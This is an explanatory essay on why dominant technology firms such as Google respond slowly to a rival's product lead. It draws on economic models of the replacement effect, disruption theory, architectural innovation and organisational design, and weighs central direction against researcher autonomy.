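# Why large technology firms struggle to answer a rival's product lead: central direction and researcher autonomy

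## Why a dominant firm can be slow to answer a rival

In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the neural-network design that underlies today's large language models. In 2022 OpenAI, a much smaller company with far less money, used that design to launch ChatGPT. Google then had to catch up, and Techzine's *How Google created the transformer model but lost the AI race* describes how it came to see the chatbot as a threat to its hold on search.

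Cases like this are much older than AI, and economists and management scholars have argued about them since at least the 1960s. An incumbent is a firm that already dominates a market when a rival's new product appears. The rival has a product lead while it sells something users prefer and the incumbent has not matched. Catch-up time runs from the rival's launch to the incumbent's first product of comparable quality. Xerox, for example, invented the core technologies of the plain-paper copier, but when competitors brought out smaller and more reliable machines in the mid-1970s, it took almost eight years to produce a competitive one. It lost half its market share in that time, according to Henderson and Clark's *Architectural Innovation* (1990).

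One explanation for such delays is how a firm directs its research. Under top-down direction, senior managers choose the goal and assign people, money and computing power to it. In a bottom-up research culture, researchers choose their own projects, and resources follow those choices. In AI firms, the scarcest resource is often compute, the processor time needed to train and run models, which competing projects have to share.

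Most firms fall somewhere between top-down direction and a bottom-up culture, and a firm can direct some parts more closely than others. Managers can plan products in detail while leaving researchers to follow their own interests, but good ideas may then pile up with nobody responsible for turning them into products. The case for leaving researchers free anyway is that nobody can reliably plan a discovery like the transformer.

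### Three reasons for a late answer

Firms respond late to a rival for at least three reasons, and the remedies differ. Managers may not want to respond, because the new product would take sales from one they already have or because the new market looks too unprofitable to pursue. They may want to respond but fail to agree on a plan or to get separate groups to work on the same one. Or the firm may lack the ideas and skills needed to make the product.

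Only the failure to decide or coordinate is a direct argument for central direction. A chief executive who controls every engineer and every processor may still prefer to protect the old product, and an order from the top does not create knowledge that nobody in the firm has. Central direction might still help indirectly. A chief executive, who answers for the whole firm's profits, might accept a loss that the head of the threatened division would fight, or might buy a company that has the missing skill. These arguments are weaker because the benefit depends on what the chief executive happens to want and know.

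It is hard to tell from outside which reason explains a firm's delay. In the mid-1950s, engineers at RCA's research centre built a prototype of a portable transistor radio. The company saw little point in a technology that seemed inferior. Sony used small transistor radios to enter the American market, for many years with technology it licensed from RCA. Because RCA already had a prototype, its early delay looks like unwillingness. But Henderson and Clark add that RCA had great difficulty matching Sony's radios even after their success was plain, and unwillingness does not explain that difficulty.

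### The replacement effect and a reply to it

The economist Kenneth Arrow published the best-known argument for why a dominant firm may be unwilling to innovate in 1962. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert, 2006) defines a firm's incentive to innovate as the profit it would earn if it invested in an innovation, minus the profit it would earn if it did not. An incumbent would earn a large profit without investing, which reduces its incentive.

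Suppose an incumbent earns 100 from its present product, and a new product that replaces it would earn 110. The incumbent would gain only 10 from the new product, while a newcomer, with no existing sales to lose, would gain the full 110. If development costs 50, the newcomer goes ahead and the incumbent does not, even though the two are equally competent and would earn the same revenue. This is the replacement effect, in which an incumbent gains less than a newcomer from a new product that displaces the incumbent's own profitable one. Shapiro (2012), in *Competition and Innovation*, credits the name to Jean Tirole. Shapiro also argues more generally that the prospect of gaining or protecting profitable sales drives innovation, so a firm that will sell plenty whether or not it innovates has a weak incentive to do so. Strong brand preferences and high switching costs make the incentive weaker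 still.

Arrow's incumbent is unusually safe, however, because nobody else can launch the new product. Its 100 is secure for as long as it does nothing. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery dropped that assumption in 1982. In their model, either the incumbent or a rival will get the new technology.

In another case with the same figures, the two firms share the market if the newcomer gets there first, and competition leaves each with 40. If the incumbent gets there first, it keeps the whole market and earns 110. Its stake in winning is therefore 110 minus 40, or 70. The newcomer earns 40 if it wins and nothing if it loses, so its stake is 40, and the incumbent should be willing to outspend it. The incumbent's old profit of 100 doesn't affect its stake, because it loses that profit either way. More generally, the incumbent has the larger stake whenever a single seller would earn more than two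 competing sellers combined (here, 110 against 80).

The reply rests on strong assumptions, which Gilbert lists: the firm that spends most wins a patent with near certainty, the patent shuts out everyone else, there is no other way into the market, and a newcomer that wins cannot strike a deal with the incumbent. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, showed that without the last assumption, when firms can sell patent rights to each other, entrants that are more efficient at developing the technology always win the race. The race to build chatbots looked little like an auction for one patent, since OpenAI could build on a paper that Google had published.

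The result also changes if the innovation is what economists call drastic, meaning the new product is so good that the old one cannot compete with it. A newcomer that wins now takes the full 110 and leaves the incumbent with nothing, so both firms have a stake of 110. Jennifer Reinganum showed in 1983 that uncertainty then gives the newcomer the stronger incentive to invest again. Research spending raises a firm's chance of success but does not guarantee it, and the incumbent keeps its old profits if the newcomer fails.

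A rough calculation shows why this matters, though Reinganum's model, a continuous race, is more complicated. If the newcomer has an even chance of success, the incumbent's stake in a drastic innovation is 60 (the average of 10 and 110), against the newcomer's 110. If the two firms would share the market, the incumbent's stake is 40 (the average of 10 and 70), the same as the newcomer's. In that case, the incumbent has a weaker incentive than the newcomer if its managers think the newcomer is unlikely to succeed, and a stronger one if they think success is likely.

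The incumbent's decision depends a good deal on what its managers believe about the rival. The replacement effect also seems to explain why an incumbent does not launch first better than why it is still behind two or three years later, because once a rival's product is on sale, the old profits are at risk whatever the incumbent does. Some reluctance may remain while most customers still buy the old product, but a long delay after the rival's launch probably needs another explanation as well.

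Arrow's argument was about cheaper ways of making the same product, and it applies less neatly to new products. Gilbert notes that an incumbent can sometimes sell the old product alongside the new one, charge different customers different prices, and earn more than a newcomer could with the new product alone. The gain of 10 in the example would then be too low. The argument for the replacement effect is strongest where the new product makes the old one obsolete.

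### How much of the delay is reluctance?

In theory, incumbents have reasons both to wait and to hurry, so which reasons are stronger is an empirical question. Igami (2017), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, measured their relative strength among makers of hard disk drives between 1981 and 1998. The industry is well suited to such a study because its products turned over so fast. Christensen (1997), in *The Innovator's Dilemma*, recalls a friend telling him that disk drives were the closest thing in business to fruit flies, which geneticists study because they live and die within a day. Successive generations of drives used disks of 14, 8, 5.25, 3.5 and 2.5 inches, and firms entered and left the industry as the sizes changed.

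The data come from an annual trade directory that covered 178 manufacturers over 23 years. According to Igami's 2013 draft, only about half of the incumbents ever moved to a new generation of drive, and those that did moved about two years after the newcomers. Igami tests three possible influences on that gap. Cannibalisation (the replacement effect) should slow incumbents down, the wish to pre-empt rivals should speed them up, and differences in the cost of innovating could do either.

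Igami's method has three steps. The first uses prices and quantities to estimate how readily buyers switched between old and new drives, and so how much a new drive would reduce sales of the old one. The second estimates production costs and the profits firms would earn with any given number of competitors. The third uses those profits in a model where firms look ahead and decide each year whether to enter, leave, carry on or adopt the new drive. It estimates the innovation costs that best fit what the firms did. Igami then simulated the industry's history again with firms that ignored one of the influences, and compared the resulting gap between incumbents and entrants with the original gap.

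Cannibalisation explains at least 57 percent of the gap in innovation between incumbents and entrants in the published version of Igami's study, up from 51 percent in the 2013 draft. Incumbents held back even though they had strong reasons to pre-empt rivals and lower estimated costs of innovating than entrants. Those lower costs weaken the case that bureaucracy is the main reason incumbents are slow, because the model treats each firm as a single decision-maker, so organisational problems would have to appear as higher costs. Igami suggests that a substantial part of what earlier researchers called organisational inertia may be cannibalisation.

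The 57 percent figure can't be assumed to hold in other industries. Disk makers all knew which size was coming next, and the study takes that knowledge as given and examines only which firms brought the product to market and when. It offers little evidence about firms that lacked the idea, or about products whose value nobody could judge beforehand. It does suggest that a delay that looks like confusion may be deliberate, and that a perfectly coordinated firm might have delayed too.

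### Disruption, and a test of it

Clayton Christensen studied the same industry in *The Rigid Disk Drive Industry* (1993) and put more of the blame on management. He describes entrants that began in new market segments, improved quickly, and eventually took over the established markets too. The theory of disruptive innovation grew out of this history.

In the theory, an incumbent keeps improving its product in the ways its best customers care about, and in time the product becomes better than most customers need. A rival then offers something that is worse by the usual measures but simpler, cheaper or more convenient, and sells it to people the incumbent has little interest in serving. The incumbent could respond, but its procedures for allocating money favour improvements for existing customers over a small market with thin margins. The rival's product gets better, and by the time the incumbent's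 main customers want it, the incumbent is in trouble.

Disruption differs from the replacement effect because it can happen without anyone calculating that a launch would cost the firm money. Each budget decision can be sensible and the firm can still end up without a product. Disruption therefore falls somewhere between unwillingness and a failure to decide. Christensen's remedy is similarly mixed, since senior managers must decide to leave a group alone. *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation* (King, 2017) explains that the advice is to set up a semi-autonomous organisation to pursue a new technology that does not suit the existing business units.

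Christensen argued that statistical tests were too blunt for his theory of disruptive innovation and that case histories were the proper evidence. Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh followed this suggestion in *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (2015), an article for MIT Sloan Management Review. They asked historians, academics, analysts and industry participants whether each of the 77 cases in Christensen's first two books on the subject, the second written with Michael Raynor, had the four elements of the theory. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Debating Disruptive Innovation* says they consulted 79 experts, while King says 82.

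| Element of the theory | Cases that fit, out of 77 | A case that does not fit, in the experts' view |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbents were steadily improving their product | 53 | Local butchers in the 1880s, whose tools had not changed for decades |
| The improvements outran what customers needed | 17 | Surgery before endoscopy |
| Incumbents could have responded but failed to | 47 | Postal services facing email |
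| Incumbents floundered | 48 | Business lenders, whose work credit scoring supported |
| All four | 7 | |

The seven matches are 9 percent of a sample that Christensen and Raynor had picked to illustrate the theory. This low share needs careful interpretation because one requirement, that products exceed customers' needs, eliminates 60 cases by itself, so at most 17 could have passed. Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* (2015) objects that the test relies on a very literal reading of the theory, and it urges more caution about the conclusion. Two of the replies by Vázquez Sampere, Bienenstock and Zuckerman (2016) rejected the conclusion outright. King and Baatartogtokh themselves would keep the theory as a warning about short-sighted managers, and they name Salesforce, QuickBooks and Amazon among the disruptions that fit it well.

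The most useful finding about slow incumbents is that in 30 of the 77 cases, the experts doubted that the incumbent could have responded at all. American law schools, for example, risked their accreditation if they taught too many hours online, and regulation restricted American airlines from competing on price until 1978. Neither central direction nor researcher autonomy seems likely to have helped them.

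The experts also described other forces that can make an incumbent look badly run. In at least 40 percent of the cases, changing conditions had increased the advantages of scale, so that only a few firms could survive, old or new. In at least 30 percent, a new opportunity attracted many entrants. Incumbents pursued it as readily as anyone, but entrants outnumbered them, so the best idea usually came from an entrant. Comparing one successful rival with one incumbent that fell behind obscures this effect, because it leaves out all the rivals that failed.

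Catching up is not always the right aim, either. Kodak responded to digital photography and for a time held 28 percent of the North American market for digital cameras, yet it ended in bankruptcy. Fujifilm made some digital cameras too, but it also used its expertise in chemicals to make other products, such as coatings for flat-panel displays, and it prospered. King concludes that managers should work out what winning is worth before they fight for it. A purely financial reading of the replacement effect supports this conclusion, since a slow incumbent may be right to stay out of a poor market.

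### When the parts are familiar and the product is not

Henderson and Clark studied incumbents that spent heavily on a new product and still built a bad one, whereas disruption theory assumes that the incumbent could build the product if it chose to. They distinguish knowledge of a product's components from knowledge of how the components fit together. An architectural innovation changes how the components fit together but not the basic idea behind each one. In their example, a maker of large ceiling fans faces competition from a portable fan. The blade, motor and controls are much the same, but size, weight and airflow affect each other in new ways.

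A dominant firm can be slow to answer a rival because its knowledge of how a product's parts fit together is built into its structure and habits. Once an industry has settled on a standard design, people no longer need to think about the overall arrangement, and the firm organises itself around the parts. At a fan maker, for example, the motor group learns whom to call in the blade group. Engineers learn which information they can ignore, and they first try the solutions that worked last time. These habits save a lot of effort while the design is stable. When the design changes, they lead people to work on the wrong problems, and the firm may not notice because all the parts look familiar.

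Henderson and Clark tested the idea on makers of photolithographic aligners, machines that position a patterned mask over a silicon wafer so that light can print a circuit pattern. They collected cost and sales data for every development project between 1962 and 1986 and interviewed more than a hundred people. The industry went through four waves of architectural innovation, and a new entrant took the lead in each.

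Kasper Instruments is the most detailed case. By 1973 it supplied about half the market for contact aligners, in which mask and wafer touch during exposure. That year it introduced a machine that could also hold them slightly apart, which avoids damage to both. Such a proximity aligner needs an extremely accurate mechanism to set the gap, and that accuracy depends on how the mechanism works with the rest of the machine. Kasper made small changes to its existing mechanism. When customers complained, its engineers blamed errors in wafer processing, the usual cause of problems with contact aligners. When Canon brought out a much better proximity aligner, a Kasper team examined it and judged it a mere copy of their own. The team had used its old checklist, which did not include the redesigned gap mechanism. Kasper left the industry in 1981.

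GCA, a later market leader, also dismissed Nikon's rival machine as a copy. Even after it recognised the threat, it struggled to respond because it had organised its engineers by component. Nikon had improved how the optical system worked with the rest of the machine, and almost no one at GCA was responsible for that.

This evidence on central direction is mixed. GCA had a coordination problem that a senior manager with authority over every department could in principle have fixed, and formal models of authority and coordination describe how. But in nearly every case the established aligner maker invested heavily in the next generation and had little success with it. A chief executive at Kasper could have doubled the budget and still only improved the wrong machine. Concentrating resources helps only if somebody understands what the new product requires, and in a large firm that person may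 well be several levels below the one who assigns the resources.

The study is a limited test. Henderson and Clark chose the industry partly because it offered several examples of what they were looking for, and they acknowledge that the firms also had other problems. Kasper, for instance, had trouble with high-volume manufacturing and changed its top management several times in the late 1970s.

### What to ask of each case

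Google, Microsoft, Nokia, Meta and OpenAI have all had to answer a rival, but under very different conditions, so comparing them fairly requires asking the same questions about each.

The first question is who set the goal. A chief executive's announcement does not settle this, since researchers may have started the work years before. The second is what the firm pooled, which could be people, budgets, compute, or only a name and a reporting line. If the firm merged nothing that mattered, its success or failure is little evidence for or against central direction.

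Catch-up time should be measured from the rival's launch until the firm has a product of comparable quality that people use. By launch dates alone, Kasper was ahead of Canon, since it sold a machine with proximity capability years before Canon's became popular. Nearly half the aligners Kasper sold from 1974 onward had the feature, but customers rarely switched it on.

A firm that moves its best staff and most of its compute to one goal gives up the other work they would have done. If that work was research, the loss may not show for years. The firm may also lose profits on its old product, a concern that strongly influenced the disk makers.

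An incumbent can catch up or stay behind for reasons other than good or bad direction from the top, and the sequence of events can look the same. It may catch up because it already has the customers and the distribution, or because the rival stumbles. It may stay behind because a regulator restricts it, because its old product is still too profitable to put at risk, or because one entrant out of hundreds got lucky.

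## What central direction and researcher autonomy each do, in theory

Of the three reasons a firm may respond late to a rival, central direction most directly addresses a failure to decide or coordinate. Economists have modelled how this failure arises and what a firm loses if it fixes the problem by taking decisions away from the people who know most. Most of the models are about competing firms, or a manager and one subordinate, so applying them to a research laboratory takes some judgement.

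### Waiting and duplication

People who choose their own work may do the same job twice, or each may wait for somebody else to do it. Bolton and Farrell (1990), in *Decentralization, Duplication, and Delay*, show both problems in a model of two firms deciding whether to enter a market. Each firm knows its own costs but not its rival's, and in each period it can enter or wait. A firm with low costs has more to gain and enters first, while a firm with high costs waits in case its rival's are lower. This is a good way to find the lower-cost firm, because nobody has to know both firms' costs. But two low-cost firms will both enter, and two high-cost firms may wait a long time for each other.

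The same thing can happen inside a company. Suppose two teams could each build a product worth 10. Building it costs each team either 2 or 5, with equal probability, and only the team itself knows which. A team with a cost of 2 starts at once, and a team with a cost of 5 waits a round to see what the other does.

- A quarter of the time both teams are cheap. Both start, the firm pays 4 for one product, and it is left with 6.
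- Half the time only one team is cheap. It does the work and the firm is left with 8.
- A quarter of the time both are expensive. They lose a round before one of them starts, and the firm is left with 5 minus the cost of the delay.

If delay carries no penalty, the firm does slightly better by leaving the teams alone. They average 6.75, while a manager who knows neither team's costs and picks one at random would average 6.5. If a lost round subtracts 3, however, the teams' average falls to 6, and the manager does better by choosing at once, despite knowing less than either team.

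How much the teams know privately matters too. If an expensive team needed 4 instead of 5, the two methods would tie at 7 with no cost of delay, and any urgency would favour the manager. Bolton and Farrell likewise favour decentralisation if the decision can wait or if people privately know a lot that a central planner does not, and favour central control if the problem is urgent and such knowledge matters less.

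A rival's product lead creates that kind of urgency, so this is probably the best argument for direction in a firm that has fallen behind. The argument applies mainly to a few large teams. Bolton and Farrell also find that the coordination problems disappear as the number of actors becomes very large, provided everyone knows how costs are distributed. The firms in their model cannot talk to each other, a strong assumption for two teams in the same company.

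### Projects too large for one team

In the example above, either team could do the job alone. Some projects, such as training a large AI model, need more resources than any one team has. Training with half the necessary compute may produce a much weaker model, or nothing useful.

Suppose five teams have 100 processors each, and each team can use them for a project worth 10. A large training run would need 400 processors and be worth 60. The firm should do it, since it would give up four projects worth 40 in total. But if the team that leads the run gets most of the credit, the other three contributors each lose a project and gain little. Even if all four share the credit equally, at 15 each, a team that commits its processors first gets nothing until three others follow, so each has a reason to wait.

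The lead team could promise the others processor time later in exchange for their help. That takes negotiation, and any one of the four can hold out for more if the fifth team won't take its place. A manager with the authority to reassign all 400 processors doesn't need to negotiate.

The gain from pooling the processors depends on the manager's estimate of 60 being right. If the run has only an even chance of working, it is worth 30 on average, which is 10 less than the firm would get without pooling. Pooling also replaces four small bets with one large one, which is unwise when nobody knows which approach will work.

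### When several people can say no

Large firms also often require too many people to approve a project before it can proceed, a problem that people confuse with a lack of direction. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, studied how the arrangement of decision makers affects the mistakes an organisation makes. Everyone who judges projects sometimes rejects a good one or accepts a bad one. In what they call a hierarchy, a project needs approval at each level, while in a polyarchy any one of several decision makers can approve it.

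Suppose two reviewers each accept a good project with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.3, and they make mistakes independently. If both must accept, a good project passes 64 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8). If one acceptance is enough, a good project is turned down only when both reject it, which happens 4 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2).

| Rule | Good projects that pass | Bad projects that pass |
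|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 80% | 30% |
| Both of two reviewers must agree | 64% | 9% |
| Either of two reviewers is enough | 96% | 51% |

Which two-reviewer rule is better depends on how common good projects are and how much they gain compared with what bad ones lose. The lenient rule lets through 32 more of every 100 good projects than the strict rule, and 42 more of every 100 bad ones. If good and bad proposals are equally common, the lenient rule is better when a good project gains at least 1.3 times what a bad one loses. If only one proposal in twenty is good, the gain has to be about 25 times the loss. Early research may well meet that standard, because a failed experiment can waste only a few months' work while a successful one can lead to a line of products. Changes to a product that a billion people already use often will not meet it.

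The strict rule blocks many more good projects as the number of reviewers grows. Suppose a launch needs the consent of ten people, from teams such as legal, privacy, security and brand, and each independently approves a good project 90 percent of the time. The chance that all ten approve is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent, so the firm loses about two-thirds of its good projects even though each reviewer is being reasonable. To get 90 percent of them through, each reviewer would have to approve a good project about 99 percent of the time.

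These figures assume that the reviewers' objections are unrelated. If the reviewers tend to object to the same projects, more will pass. If they always agree, 90 percent will pass, but nine of the ten reviews will be redundant. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, also worked out how much agreement a committee should require. Requiring at least six of the ten reviewers to approve would pass more than 99 percent of good projects, and about 5 percent of bad ones if each reviewer accepts a bad project with probability 0.3. A firm could not sensibly outvote its lawyers on whether a product is legal, but it could turn some of the other vetoes into advice.

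A firm where many people can veto a project has neither central direction nor researcher autonomy. Its researchers cannot go ahead with the work they have chosen, and no senior manager has chosen other work for them. From outside, this can look like a bottom-up culture because nobody seems to be in charge. It also makes a later recovery hard to interpret. If a project speeds up after the chief executive takes it over, the reason may be a better choice of goal, or only that most reviewers can no longer block it. The firm could have removed those vetoes without telling any researcher what to work on.

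### What overruling people costs

The case for autonomy starts with how people behave when someone else can overrule them. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A chief executive may have the right to choose every project and still approve whatever the engineers recommend, because the engineers know more.

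In their model, a manager and a subordinate (here, a researcher) must choose one of several projects that look alike at first. Some are so bad that neither would want to choose blindly. Each can put effort into finding out what the projects are worth, and more effort makes finding out more likely. They have different favourites, but each also gets something from the other's favourite.

Suppose the manager has formal authority. If she learns the facts, she chooses the option she prefers. If only the researcher learns them, she does best to accept the researcher's recommendation, because otherwise she must do nothing or risk a terrible choice. The researcher then has real authority. But the researcher benefits from the effort of learning the facts only when the manager has not learned them too.

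Let E be the probability that the manager finds out, b the researcher's benefit from their favourite project, and β the share of that benefit they still get from the manager's favourite. Finding out is worth (1 − E)b to the researcher when the manager can overrule them, and (1 − βE)b when the researcher has the right to decide. The second value is higher whenever β is below 1. For example, if E is 0.5 and β is 0.6, the values are 0.5b and 0.7b. Because a higher E reduces the researcher's gain from finding out, a manager who studies every project closely can end up with less information from researchers.

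If the researcher makes the decision, the firm may get a project that interests the researcher more than it helps the firm. Suppose each side values its own favourite at 1 and the other's at 0.6. Suppose also that effort reduces the researcher's payoff by 0.625 times the square of the researcher's chance of finding out, and the manager's payoff by the square of hers. If the manager keeps the decision, the researcher finds out 53 percent of the time and the manager's net payoff is 0.43. If the researcher decides, those figures rise to 74 percent and 0.46. But if the researcher's favourite is worth only 0.4 to the firm, the manager should keep control, because her net payoff is 0.35 with it and 0.31 without it. Whether the firm gains from autonomy therefore depends heavily on how closely the researchers' interests match its own.

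Promising to listen may not be enough, because a manager who knows a better option will be tempted to overrule researchers, and they expect this. Aghion and Tirole suggest that having too many subordinates can make the promise credible, since an overloaded manager cannot investigate everything. In their model, each manager in the best-run firm always has somewhat more subordinates than he or she could supervise efficiently. A manager can also build a reputation for stepping in only on important matters.

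Two of their results apply to a firm that is behind a rival. The first is that when a product will soon be obsolete, a manager has less to gain from a long investigation and is more likely to approve a subordinate's proposal after a quick look. This can be true even if urgency favours a central choice, as Bolton and Farrell argue. A chief executive may take control of the goal and set it in a day, but then have no time to check how the engineers propose to reach it, which gives them more control over the method.

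The second concerns imitation. Aghion and Tirole predict that firms are more likely to leave a decision with a division when the change is innovative than when it is imitative, because senior managers can learn about an imitation from other firms' experience. They describe the evidence for this as weak, but the logic is appealing. Before a rival's launch, the researchers may be the only people in the firm who know that a product is possible. Afterwards the chief executive knows it too and can see that customers want it, so the firm loses less information by directing research centrally than it would have before the launch.

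A firm learns much more from a rival's launch about what to build than about how to build it. Even with Canon's aligner in front of them, Kasper's engineers mistook it for a copy of their own.

Firms sometimes supervise their newer businesses more closely than their mature ones. Aghion and Tirole cite General Electric in the 1980s, where the corporate office controlled mature businesses through budgets and bonuses and otherwise largely left them alone, but was closely involved in aircraft engines, aerospace and medical equipment. Their explanation is that good measures of performance make it safer to let managers decide, and performance is hard to measure when the product is new. So uncertainty can be a reason for closer supervision as well as for more freedom.

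### Freedom early, direction late

One way to reconcile these arguments is to give researchers freedom at one stage of a project and take it away at another. Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008), in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, worked out when to make the change. They compare universities, where scientists choose their own approach, with firms, where a manager can tell them which approach to take. Scientists value the choice and accept lower pay to have it, but they may pursue something more interesting and less useful.

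An idea in the model has to pass through a series of stages, and it earns nothing until it has passed them all. The paper gives the example of a drug worth $10 billion that needs ten successful stages. At the last stage, scientists' salaries are trivial compared with the drug's value, and it matters most that everyone works on the drug. At the first stage, there may be only a one-in-a-thousand chance that the other nine will succeed, so success at this stage is worth about $10 million. If a directed scientist costs $200,000 a year and a free one $100,000, it may be better to hire free scientists and accept that some will work on other things.

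When one scientist works at each stage, direction is better than freedom if the chance of success at that stage, multiplied by the value of reaching the next one, is greater than the scientist's dislike of having to take the less attractive approach. The value of reaching the next stage rises as the idea advances, so it is best to switch from freedom to direction once and never switch back, even if some later stages are much harder than earlier ones.

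In one of the paper's numerical examples, which has eight stages and allows several scientists at each, the best policy leaves scientists free for the first three stages and directs them for the last five. If direction begins after the first stage instead, the chance of getting a product falls from 7.8 percent to 4.4 percent, because directed scientists are more expensive and a firm hires too few of them for a project that will probably fail. The example exaggerates the difference in pay by setting academic pay at zero. The paper estimates the real gap at roughly 20 to 30 percent of salary, based on Scott Stern's study of job offers to new biology PhDs.

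Freedom is even more valuable in an extended version of the model, where a scientist who ignores the practical task may have an idea that starts several new lines of research. A firm will not allow the scientist to ignore the task if the new lines are too far from a product to be profitable at a firm's wages, even when they would be well worth pursuing at a university's lower wages.

Aghion and colleagues also apply the argument to research inside companies, and mention that Google and 3M apparently let some employees spend a day a week on their own interests. In this version, a manager has to work to learn enough to give useful orders, and doing so is not worth much effort while a project is far from a product. As the project gets closer, managers pay more attention and become more authoritarian.

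A company cannot bind itself to leave researchers alone, because a manager who sees a better use for a scientist can reassign them. A university's rules make that promise fairly secure. A rival's product lead makes reassignment more tempting, and managers may reassign even researchers whose work is far from any product. The wage argument also fits a rich technology firm less well than a drug start-up, because a rich firm can offer both freedom and high pay. Its researchers might respond to direction by leaving instead of demanding higher salaries.

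### Intel and memory chips

The models so far mostly treat top management as a single well-meaning manager who may lack information. Intel's history shows how the rest of a company can act on information before top management does. Intel invented dynamic random access memory (DRAM), a standard type of computer memory chip, and had long seen itself as "the DRAM company" (Burgelman, 1991, *Intel Corporation (C) Strategy for the 1990's*). In 1985, under heavy pressure from Japanese manufacturers, it decided to leave the DRAM business.

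Robert Burgelman, a Stanford professor who studied the exit, wrote in 1994 that the change had begun well before that decision. Intel assigned factory capacity by the profit margin each product earned on a silicon wafer. As competition pushed memory prices down, the middle managers who applied this rule gave more capacity to microprocessors, and DRAM was already a minor product by the time top management changed the official strategy. *Progress model of strategic business exit* (Burgelman, 1996) maps what managers at each level did as resources moved to better opportunities.

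The warnings also came from below. Stanford Graduate School of Business (1996) describes managers who returned from Japan saying that people there had derided them. Burgelman and Andrew Grove, then Intel's chief executive, thought such warnings usually come from middle managers or the sales force, who spend more time outside the company.

In Aghion and Tirole's terms, top management had formal authority over the strategy, while middle managers had real authority over much of the capacity. The case gives limited support to autonomy. The middle managers were applying a company rule, and they had a profitable alternative whose margins they could compare with DRAM's. The same rule would have denied capacity to a new product that had no margin yet, and Christensen blamed something similar for the failure of established disk-drive makers. Only top management could close the DRAM business. This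 is also a single case, from a firm that went on to do very well.

### Protecting the search for new ideas

Intel's managers were moving resources between two products the company already knew how to make, which is a different problem from finding something new. In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, March (1991) calls the search for new possibilities "exploration" and the use and improvement of what is already known "exploitation". Both need the same money and people, but the returns from exploration are less certain, come later, and often benefit a different part of the organisation from the one that did the exploring.

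Exploitation therefore tends to displace exploration even if nobody decides that it should. A team that improves an existing product soon sees results, which justify more work on it, and the team gets better at that work. Alternatives then look worse, partly because nobody has practiced them. A firm can gradually abandon exploratory research through a series of reasonable decisions.

March used a simulation to study how quickly members of an organisation should adopt its official views. The simulated world has 30 features, each with one of two possible values. Fifty people start with random beliefs about these features and may have no belief about some of them. The organisation's official beliefs start out blank. People gradually adopt the official beliefs, while the official beliefs move towards the majority view among people who are right about more features than the organisation is. Nobody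 can check the world directly. Everyone eventually agrees, though some of their shared beliefs may be false.

The organisation ended up knowing most when it learned quickly from its members and they learned slowly from it. If people conform too fast, disagreement disappears before the organisation learns what the dissenters had right. Conforming quickly helps each person at first, since the official beliefs are usually better than the average person's, but it later leaves everyone worse off.

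This supports having both researchers who are slow to conform and leaders who are quick to adopt what the best of them find. A laboratory whose managers ignore its discoveries lacks the second. The simulation also understates how hard the leaders' job is, because the simulated organisation can always tell which members know more than it does. In a real laboratory, working out which researchers are right may be most of the problem. Slow conformity also delays agreement, which is a serious disadvantage when a rival already has a product on sale.

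Charles O'Reilly and Michael Tushman proposed that a firm pursue exploration and exploitation at the same time, in separate units with their own staff, processes and cultures, under a common senior leadership. This resembles Christensen's semi-autonomous organisation but puts more emphasis on the shared leadership, which can protect the new unit's budget and give it access to the established business's customers and technology. The proposal does not remove the replacement effect, because it depends on leaders being willing to let the new unit hurt the old one. Separation may also cause trouble when both units need the same scarce resource, such as compute.

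Siggelkow and Levinthal (2003), in *Temporarily Divide to Conquer*, considered using central direction and autonomy at different times. They simulated firms searching for a good combination of activities after a change in their environment. Some firms made every decision centrally, some let two divisions decide independently, and others started with independent divisions and later reunited them. When the activities affected each other widely, temporary decentralisation could beat both permanent structures.

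A firm can gain by letting its divisions ignore how they affect each other. Suppose two divisions contribute 5 each. If the first redesigned its product, its own contribution would rise to 7 and the second's would fall to 2. A central manager who tests one change at a time would reject the redesign, because the total would fall from 10 to 9. An independent first division would go ahead. The second division would then look for a way to recover and find that a matching redesign raises its contribution to 6, bringing the total to 13. A central manager could have found this by testing both changes together, but with dozens of connected choices there are far too many combinations to test.

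Independence has to end at some point because the divisions may otherwise keep making changes that damage each other. Reuniting them lets the firm settle on a combination that works as a whole. This suggests that a firm could be right to let laboratories pursue separate directions for years and also right to merge them later. This finding is hard to turn into practical advice because managers deciding when to merge two laboratories don't get a score for every combination they try, as a simulated firm does.

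### Coordination without a centre

The case for central direction assumes that people who need to coordinate cannot do so on their own. Business historians and executives have disagreed about this. Alfred Chandler thought a firm without a managerial hierarchy was little more than a federation of offices. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, gave his division managers wide authority and set up committees where they could exchange ideas. In 1923 he created the General Technical Committee, which brought together engineers from the divisions but left each division its right to decide.

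*When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008) uses a model to explain how both could be right. Two division managers each know their own local conditions. Each division's decision should suit those conditions but also fit with the other's. A multinational, for example, can save money by selling one design everywhere, but loses sales where local tastes differ. The managers either tell headquarters what they know and let it decide, or talk to each other and decide for themselves. Either way, they can exaggerate, because nobody can verify what they say.

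Headquarters learns less from the managers as coordination becomes more important, even though that is when central control might seem most useful. The managers know that headquarters will impose a compromise, so they exaggerate more to pull it in their own favour. When the managers decide for themselves, a greater need to coordinate makes them more willing to listen to each other, since a failure would hurt them both. Headquarters still receives better information than the managers give each other, but this advantage shrinks as the need to coordinate grows, and eventually disappears.

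Decentralisation can be the better structure even when coordination is extremely important, provided the managers care enough about each other's results. Central control works better when managers mainly want profits for their own divisions and the need to coordinate is large. Alonso and colleagues point out that Bolton and Farrell rule out communication, which probably explains much of the difference between the two papers. Two teams that can talk, and that both gain if the firm does well, may not need a manager to stop them from duplicating work.

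Their argument is less reassuring when teams share a stock of compute. The model's managers try to make two decisions fit together, and each can gain from a good fit, but processors that one team uses are not available to another. If researchers' careers depend on the results of their own projects, their interests conflict where the firm most needs them to agree. Bonuses tied to the whole firm's results might help, but only if they outweighed the credit a researcher gets from leading a successful project.

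### What the models predict

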